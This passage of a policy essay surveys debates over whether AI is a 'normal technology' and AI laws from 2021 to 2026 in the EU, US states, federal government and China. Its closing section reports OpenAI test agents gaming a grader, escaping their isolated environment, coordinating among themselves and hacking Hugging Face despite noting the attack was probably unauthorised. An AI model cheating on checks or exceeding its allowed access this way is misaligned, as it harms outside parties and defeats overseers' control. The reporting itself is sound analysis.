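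Some of these policies would be harder to reverse than others, since a legislature can repeal a licensing law but a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The economics of irreversible decisions gives some reason to delay releasing a model whose dangers nobody yet understands, if testing can reveal them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that repeal is hard in practice, because governments seldom give up powers and companies lobby to keep licensing rules that benefit them.

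In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, questioned whether spreading AI widely would make it easier to respond to a shock. It asked whether a government could cut off money to terrorists faster in a world with a few large banks or in one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It said it did not want to ban open models while leaving large companies alone, since it expected those companies to reach dangerous abilities first. It supported many of the same measures as Narayanan and Kapoor, including incident reports and whistleblower protection.

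### The case against extraordinary intervention

In May 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute published Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which defines the extraordinary interventions they oppose by three features. Such an intervention restricts people because of harm that is expected but not yet demonstrated. It limits the freedom of people who would not cause the harm themselves, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. It also avoids the ordinary process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. A policy can have these features to different degrees, and the more strongly it has them, the better the justification it needs.

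They describe American export controls on chips as a modest intervention and accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, but they object to relying on such measures for long. Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has worked as well as it has partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, and estimate that the models available to everyone are a few months behind the best ones.

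Their historical example is encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. In the 1990s the American government feared that criminals would use encryption to hide their communications, so it restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and government decisions later removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The episode is a good warning about the harm that restricting a useful technology can do. It also shows that a government can lift such restrictions when they prove mistaken, which weakens the fear that emergency powers only grow.

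Kapoor and Narayanan's strongest example of resilience is computer security. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and many of these tools are free to download. Attackers could use them, but so could the software's maintainers, who had better access to it and fixed the flaws they found. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was painful, when teenagers brought down major websites, and that AI may again give attackers an advantage. They worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, which have few experts and often run old software.

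A policy of resilience needs money and cooperation from all these bodies, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is not good at providing either. Restricting a few companies is easier and more satisfying, because it puts the burden on those who create the risk. This is a serious difficulty for their position, because if governments fail to build defences, opposing restrictions leaves people with neither form of protection. Even if restrictions provide only a few extra months, that time is valuable to a hospital that is replacing its computers.

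The two policies can therefore support each other, provided the delay leads to repairs. A government that only restricted models would postpone the same attack, not prevent it.

### AI that improves AI

The AI Futures Project's main objection was that AI would stop following the pattern set by electricity once it could improve itself. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group predicted that this would happen within two to ten years. Through *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems would do the research that produced better AI systems, which would do the next round of research faster. Electric motors helped people manufacture better motors but did not design them.

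The group thought this would bypass the slow stages of adoption, at least at first. An AI laboratory can use a new model internally on the day it finishes training, without having to persuade hospitals or factories to change. The group expected the laboratories, governments and armed forces to matter most, and pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor had left military AI out of their analysis. It also doubted that AI would always need decades of practice in the real world. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, which suggests that self-driving cars progressed slowly because they learned inefficiently.

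Narayanan gave the fullest reply in his keynote to a machine learning conference in July 2026. He said that the comparison with earlier technologies held "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement, but argued that people were treating several different achievements as one. An AI might build a better successor without being able to do most economically valuable work or becoming a superintelligence. A new medical treatment, for instance, may need trials with thousands of patients over 10 to 15 years, and a more capable AI cannot make patients' bodies respond sooner.

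Narayanan also distinguished tasks whose results a computer can check from tasks whose results it can't. He expected self-improvement to make AI faster and more efficient, because those qualities are easy to measure, but to do less for its creativity. He thought language models were nowhere near making the surprising connections associated with great scientific discoveries. Part of that judgement looked doubtful within months. Carollo and colleagues cite OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluid flow, as a sign that AI was already speeding up research. The result fits Narayanan's distinction, because a computer can check a mathematical proof, but it is hard to describe as only a gain in efficiency.

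The reply about clinical trials is strong when applied to benefits but does less to rule out harm. A new drug has to be safe and effective before anyone will use it, and that takes time. A program that breaks into a power company's network needs no approval or loyal customers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They revised parts of it in September 2026.

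The two sides also disagreed about what to do while the answer remains unknown. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could find out. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements settled the question. They think people would notice an AI taking orders too literally in minor jobs, long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

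The AI Futures Project replied that the world had been in a similar position in early March 2020, when some people considered a global COVID-19 pandemic too speculative to act on. It argued that deep uncertainty does not justify acting as though there were no danger. That is right, but it does not show that misalignment is as dangerous as the virus was. The asteroid also supports the argument to some extent, because astronomers needed telescopes ready to track it before they could rule out a collision.

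### What "normal" covers

Derek Thompson, an American journalist, accepted one half of the essay's thesis and rejected the other. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) called the essay one of the wisest things he had read about AI, and listed the kinds of trouble a normal technology can cause. It may create financial bubbles and monopolies, as railways and the oil industry did, and destroy some jobs while creating others. It may also go through years of dangerous chaos before regulators catch up, as coal mining and meatpacking did, and set off a contest between attack and defence, as with guns and armour.

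By May 2026 the economic evidence seemed to Thompson to fit the comparison. American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had once looked vulnerable. He was more worried about safety. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He cited a forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that self-improving AI had a 60% chance of arriving by 2028.

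Thompson's comparison shows a real difference in how the dangers of cars and language models appear. A model trained on general text and code may turn out to be good at finding security flaws, and its developers may learn this only by testing it, whereas a car designed for speed does not unexpectedly become able to fly. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, Thompson thought such emergent abilities justified stopping companies from selling products that were too dangerous, though he did not specify the rules he wanted. The difference is at least a strong reason to test each new model broadly, because its makers' intentions are not enough to predict what it can do.

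Ethan Zuckerman, a scholar of digital media, raised a related doubt in Prospect in 2025. He was sympathetic to the thesis but thought "normal" suggested that AI behaves in ways people understand. For about a day in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. In July, after an update, it called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project cited the July episode against the idea that companies would test AI carefully before trusting it with anything important. In its view, the least cautious companies determine how fast AI spreads.

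Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that AI's effects would be predictable. In their 2025 guide, they admitted that harm from chatbots that flatter vulnerable users had surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened. They concluded that governments should prepare to respond quickly to effects nobody foresaw. This approach is sensible, but it works only if the early harm is small enough for a society to survive and respond.

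*AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. This may be so, but it is not an argument against the essay's thesis.

### How fast chatbots have spread

A simpler objection is that chatbots have spread much faster than electricity did. About a third of American homes had electricity in 1920, nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, according to a survey of just over 5,000 people that Fortune (2024) described. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that people have taken up AI faster than most of the household technologies it examines.

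Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can have access to a technology without using it deeply. A chatbot runs on a phone that its user already owns, often free of charge, whereas an electricity company had to run a cable to each house and the family then had to pay for wiring and appliances. But most people in the 2024 survey who had tried generative AI used it rarely, and it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. That is an average of 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. The estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125% and 0.875%, which implies that workers were about a quarter more productive during the hours they used it.

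In their guide, they also report that nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The AI Futures Project cites a different study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. The two surveys almost certainly measured different things, and either would count a doctor who asked only once.

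The figure for thinking models also shows how quickly depth of use can change. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to longer thinking automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that the use of thinking models rose dramatically. This happened because the company changed a default setting, without users retraining or reorganising their work.

Growth also slowed less than the guide suggests. The guide notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but took roughly another year to reach 200 million, once the first curious users had joined. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that weekly users then rose from under 400 million in January 2025 to nearly 800 million later that year. Few governments could study a new harm, write a rule and enforce it in that time.

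Businesses have changed more slowly. Carollo and colleagues, who completed most of their analysis in June 2026, found that consumers and companies were adopting AI rapidly, but most American companies still used it lightly or not at all. Its effects on national productivity and employment had so far appeared small. In November 2026 the historian Lee Vinsel wrote in his newsletter, How to Think About Technology, that people's adoption of generative AI was so normal that it was boring.

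Narayanan offered a technical reason for this in his July keynote. His group had tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose steeply, but their reliability improved by only 5 to 10 percentage points. Two agents can both score 70% on an ordinary benchmark but differ in reliability. One might complete the same 70% of tasks every time, so a company can give it those tasks and leave the rest to people. The other might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, which makes it almost useless without supervision.

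The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI's economic benefits are arriving gradually, but some of its harms may arrive faster. Discrimination by a hiring tool grows as more employers adopt it, so slow adoption gives regulators time. A chatbot can harm a lonely teenager after a few weeks of use, even if it has no measurable effect on the economy, and the number of people exposed to this risk has grown very quickly.

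Access matters even more for deliberate attacks. An agent too unreliable for ordinary work may still be useful to a criminal who can try a thousand times and may need only one success. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their May 2026 essay that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their confidence about misuse depends on defenders gaining more from AI than attackers do, which cannot be inferred from the 40 years that factories took to reorganise around electricity.

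## What governments put into law and institutions, 2021 to 2026

In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts laws for the European Union (EU), proposed the first comprehensive law on AI. Its rules depended on how a program was used. The same program could go unregulated in a video game, face strict checks if an employer used it to sort job applications, and be illegal if a government used it to score citizens' behaviour. The proposal dealt mainly with present harms like those COMPAS and the Dutch benefits system had caused.

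The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, keeps this scheme. The European Commission describes four levels of risk. The top level covers banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. "High-risk" uses, such as sorting CVs, scoring loan applicants or examining visa applications, are legal but require checks before sale. For chatbots and deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Everything else, including spam filters, carries no new duties.

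### How a law about uses came to cover models

A general-purpose model has no single use, so it does not fit any of these levels. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) notes that the original proposal contained nothing on such models, and that by August 2021 people were calling for them to be regulated. Slovenia, which chaired the Council of national governments that autumn, added the first article about them, but it mostly exempted them from the law. Selling a general-purpose system did not bring it under the law, and the duties fell on whoever adapted it for a regulated use.

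The Council had changed its position by December 2022, when its agreed text included rules for general-purpose AI, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*. ChatGPT had been released only six days earlier, so its success can't explain that decision, though it helps explain what followed. In June 2023 Parliament proposed a separate layer of duties for the underlying models. Several governments, including those of France, Germany and Italy, challenged Parliament's position, and negotiators settled the matter in December after a 36-hour session, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Parliament approved the final law in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

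Gstrein and his co-authors see the act as a shift from reactive to proactive governance. The act was proactive about catastrophes, since none had occurred, but ChatGPT was already in wide use when Parliament wrote its rules for AI models.

### Duties and powers over the most capable models

The strictest model rules apply to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials presume that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 was ten times higher. The Commission can also designate a smaller model based on its capabilities, and can change the threshold as technology improves. These powers partly answer the objection that a computing threshold misses small but capable models, provided officials learn about those models in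 time.

*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives developers of these models four duties. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model from theft and intrusion. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Most of these are future risks, but the last two also cover damage already happening.

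These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. The office can demand documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

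The AI Office needs people who understand frontier models to use these powers, and it has few of them. Christoph cites a recommendation that it should have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. He expects the office to rely partly on a voluntary code of practice, which signatories can use to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not, and companies that have not signed can expect more questions.

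A larger difficulty is when the law begins to apply. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces an exemption for research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Tests "in real world conditions" are not exempt, but the act uses that phrase for planned trials, so it may not cover an accident in a laboratory. The scope of the exemption became a practical question after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Some lawyers think the exemption covers the tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

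### Later dates for high-risk uses

The rules for high-risk uses were also due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The resulting law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules would have applied. Rules for hiring, education, border control and other sensitive uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as lifts and toys from 2 August 2028.

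The EU therefore began enforcing its rules on frontier models 16 months before its rules on hiring tools, although it had proposed the law with uses like hiring in mind. Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had scrapped an experimental recruiting program because it marked down women's CVs. If that counts as the first recognisable harm, the control lag for hiring tools will be at least nine years. Discrimination in hiring was already illegal throughout the EU, but a rejected applicant rarely knows that a program ranked her, or why.

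Legislators acted much faster on one present harm. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating X after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexual images of real people, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission used the Digital Services Act, an existing law on online platforms. Legislators then amended the AI Omnibus to ban AI systems that make such images without consent or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than a year after the investigation began. The images were more visible than most harms from hiring software and easy to trace to a product, and legislators could add the ban to a bill already in progress.

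### Summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

While the EU was negotiating its rules on models, Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration also mentioned bias and privacy, but the summit was mainly about future risks.

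US Vice President Kamala Harris challenged that emphasis in a speech in London on the opening day. She accepted that AI might endanger humanity through cyberattacks or biological weapons. She then described an older man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes and the family of a father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

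Harris used "existential" for anything that can ruin a person's life. This argued effectively that governments should not neglect the people AI already harms. But it blurs a difference that matters to policy, because a court can free a wrongly imprisoned man and change how police use the software, while no one would be alive after human extinction to learn from it.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. The promises were voluntary, but the EU's code of practice and several American state laws later made parts of them legal duties.

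The emphasis changed in February 2025, when France called its meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment, jobs and energy use. The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, Britain partly because it thought the statement didn't address national security enough. The American AI Safety Institute was left out of the meeting, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

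In February 2026 India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first summit in the series to take place in a developing country. One of the seven working groups preparing for it dealt with safe and trusted AI. The others covered subjects such as skills, scientific research and giving poorer countries access to computing power. By then the summits were largely about who would benefit from AI, rather than about present harms or future risks.

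### What changed when the institutes were renamed

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the American center would focus more on the potential of commercial AI but would continue to test for safety and vulnerabilities.

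The centre has since changed its name again, to the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST, the government's standards agency, says the centre tests models under voluntary agreements with companies, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. The centre is also supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

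Both institutes still test for dangerous abilities, although their new names suggest a retreat from future risks. They no longer work on bias and discrimination. The American list of risks is narrower than the EU's because it does not name loss of control, which is harder to demonstrate in advance than an ability to write malicious code.

Neither institute can order a company to withhold a model. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, compares the American centre's budget of about $10 million a year with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. That agency has far more products to examine and can refuse to approve them, so the gap overstates any shortage of testers, but it still fairly indicates how little the federal government has invested in independent testing of AI.

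### Colorado abandons a duty to prevent discrimination

Since Congress passed no general AI law, American states wrote their own. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the first comprehensive one, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Companies that used such systems also had to assess their effects every year.

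Colorado's AI law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged it in federal court. A magistrate judge suspended enforcement while the case continued, according to LawFuel. The legislature replaced the law with SB 26-189 by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May.

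SB 26-189 covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, in the words of Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the law drops the earlier act's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also drops the yearly assessments, but companies must still keep records and give consumers information. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

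The change moves much of the work of finding discrimination from companies to the people who suffer it. Notices and records may help a rejected applicant who suspects unfairness, but they don't show how the tool treated everyone else. It took comparisons across many people to reveal the unequal error rates of COMPAS.

### State laws on frontier models

When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in September 2024, he objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in a dangerous setting, and that smaller models might be just as harmful. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the vetoed bill's computing threshold. The main difference is that SB 1047 would have made developers liable for catastrophes and required them to be able to shut a model down, while SB 53 mainly requires them to publish information and report incidents.

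SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit *catastrophic risk*, which the law defines as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It doesn't set a maximum level of risk, so a company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

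New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers above the same revenue threshold must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits address a weakness of the Californian law, which relies heavily on companies to report accurately on their own conduct.

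California also addressed present harms. Since January 2026 another state law has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Newsom has moved closer to the bill he vetoed. According to Kornbluh, by November 2026 an expert report commissioned by Newsom had recommended that laboratories prove they can shut their models down and that state-licensed auditors oversee the largest ones continuously.

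### Washington's campaign against state laws

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Donald Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025, and his administration then tried to stop the states from regulating AI themselves. That year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year halt to the enforcement of state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) recounts.

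Trump tried again with an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and told agencies to consider attaching conditions to federal funding. The order does not itself override any state law, according to another firm, Baker Botts. It criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination by name, but its plan for national legislation would have spared state laws that protect children. The privacy group EPIC was still contesting the federal campaign almost a year later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

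The campaign went beyond rules on discrimination. In April The Next Web (2026) described the White House's strong opposition to a Republican state legislator's bill that covered only frontier developers and capped penalties at $1 million. Republicans were also divided over state rules. The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) reported that the Republican governors of Florida and Utah were pursuing them while Trump dismissed warnings from AI insiders as a "HOAX".

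In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a compromise draft bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that it would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, states could not enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. That wording would probably suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act but leave states free to regulate hiring tools. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about advanced AI.

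By the end of November, members of Congress had proposed much stricter rules. According to Kornbluh, a bill from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would require government-assigned testers to check models before release or wide internal use, and would let states go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban recursive self-improvement. Neither proposal had become law, and companies were still working under voluntary testing and an accord the White House called "morally binding".

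Congress dealt directly with one present harm in the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

### Using existing law

Some people tried to control AI with laws that predate it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

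A company that advertises careful testing and does not do it may have deceived its customers, so the FTC can turn a public promise into something close to a legal duty. This makes the frameworks that SB 53 requires more useful. But the FTC has less basis for a deception charge against a company that promises little. To prove unfairness, it must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. A leak of private conversations fits that test more easily than a small chance of a catastrophe that would mostly affect people who are not customers.

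On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to stop further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Their evidence includes warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

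The lawsuit uses a law designed mainly for existing misconduct to prevent a harm that has not happened. The request has some legal basis, because Californian courts can order a company to stop an unfair practice. But a private plaintiff normally has to show that it has already lost money or property because of the practice, and a judge may be reluctant to halt a whole industry when legislators have chosen to require reports instead. Even if the case fails, the companies may have to explain under oath how their warnings fit with their conduct.

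### China's rules and its plans for more

China regulated AI one application at a time. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, prohibit companies from using them to charge customers unfairly different prices and require delivery platforms to protect their workers' rights. Rules on synthetic media took effect in January 2023, and rules on generative AI that August. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launching a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

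These Chinese rules impose stricter requirements before any harm occurs than most American rules do, but their strictness is not a good measure of safety. They cover fraud, discrimination and privacy, but also political speech that the Communist Party wants to suppress. Like the EU's act, the generative AI rules exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they do little about accidents inside a laboratory.

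In November 2026 the Chinese government signalled that it would pay more attention to future risks. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of a system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That month an essay in Qiushi, the party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The agency's announcement is a plan, and it leaves open whether regulators will supervise models before release or only afterwards.

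### The laws by type of harm and timing

| Law | Main type of harm | Before the fact | After the fact | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | Present | Security assessment and registration | Correction, penalties | August 2023 |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Present | Ban | Fines | February 2025, with sexual deepfakes added in December 2026 |
| US Take It Down Act | Present | None | Prosecution, removal of images | May 2025, with removal duties from May 2026 |
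| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Mostly future | Testing and risk reduction | Incident reports, withdrawal, fines | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Future | Published framework and model reports | Incident reports, penalties | January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Present | Notices and documentation | Consumer rights, penalties | January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Future | Published framework | Incident reports, fines | January 2027 |
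| Illinois SB 315 | Future | Yearly audits from 2028 | Incident reports | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Present | Risk, data and accuracy checks | Suspension, incident reports, fines | December 2027 and August 2028 |

Most of these laws impose some controls before a harm is identified and others afterward, so few governments have chosen to rely only on later controls. Outside China, however, none of these laws requires a frontier developer to get official approval before releasing a model. As with American cars, the developer checks its own work and the government can intervene later, but much of what the developer must do is set by its own framework or a voluntary code instead of a government standard.

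The table also understates protection against present harms, because general laws on discrimination, privacy, fraud and defective products apply to AI too. Fewer existing laws deal with dangerous abilities in a model that has not yet hurt anyone. That gap could reasonably explain the number of new laws on future risks, so those laws don't prove that legislators care less about discrimination.

### A hiring tool and a hacking model under two sets of rules

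Suppose a retailer uses a program that ranks job applicants and marks down women who have taken career breaks. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply in December 2027, the program's developer will have to check its data for bias, test its accuracy and document how it works before selling it. Developers of most hiring tools can do this without an outside inspector.

The European Commission's *Article 26* will also require the retailer to appoint competent people to oversee a high-risk system, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using one. If the retailer has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must stop using it and inform the developer and the national regulator. According to the Austrian regulator RTR, a rejected woman will also be able to ask for a clear explanation of the tool's role in the decision if the decision significantly affected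 her. National authorities will normally enforce these rules, but the AI Office will take over if one company made both the tool and the general-purpose model underneath it. Until December 2027, the woman has to rely on data protection law and older laws against discrimination.

In California, SB 53 would not help her because it doesn't address bias. But under employment regulations in force since October 2025, an employer can be liable for discrimination by an automated system. The employer must keep the system's data for four years, and a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, though the rules don't require testing. The woman can complain to the state's Civil Rights Department and then sue. From January 2027, privacy rules will also provide for notices and access to information about some automated decisions. California therefore offers a remedy earlier than the EU's AI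 Act does, though mostly after the employer has rejected the applicant.

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue trains a model using 3 × 10^26 operations, and testers find that it can break into corporate networks. The model is above both computing thresholds. In the EU, the developer must notify the Commission, investigate the danger, reduce it and protect the model from theft. If the developer releases the model anyway, the AI Office can demand evidence, run its own tests and order a withdrawal, even if no attack has occurred.

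California's SB 53 requires the developer to follow its published framework and, by the time it releases the model, to publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, which could reveal a danger before release. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law gives no agency the power to withdraw a dangerous model.

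The two laws also define dangerous events differently. SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An attack that a criminal directed step by step might therefore fall outside that part of the definition, however much damage it did. The EU counts cyberattacks as a systemic risk whether or not a person directs them. But under its rules, a disruption of critical infrastructure is a serious incident only if it is serious and irreversible, or if the attack also injures someone, violates their rights or seriously damages property. An attack that shut down a power company's billing system for a week but did no lasting damage might not need reporting under either law, even though it would be a useful warning of what the model could do.

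## What the events of 2026 showed about both kinds of harm

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had no part in the test. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, called it the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment and hacking another company. Later that month, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during a British government test.

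### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit security flaws, to decide what safeguards they needed. It ran them in isolated virtual computers as agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one, and switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around their isolation, reached the internet and broke into outside systems. A research model that OpenAI had never intended to release did most of this.

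The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but had read online that the grader would also check how they found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

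OpenAI compares this with its boat-racing program of 2016, which also pursued points in an unintended way but could do no damage outside its game. The agents of 2026 were set to work separately, but they improvised a message board, shared discoveries and divided up the work. Some wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, and then went ahead.

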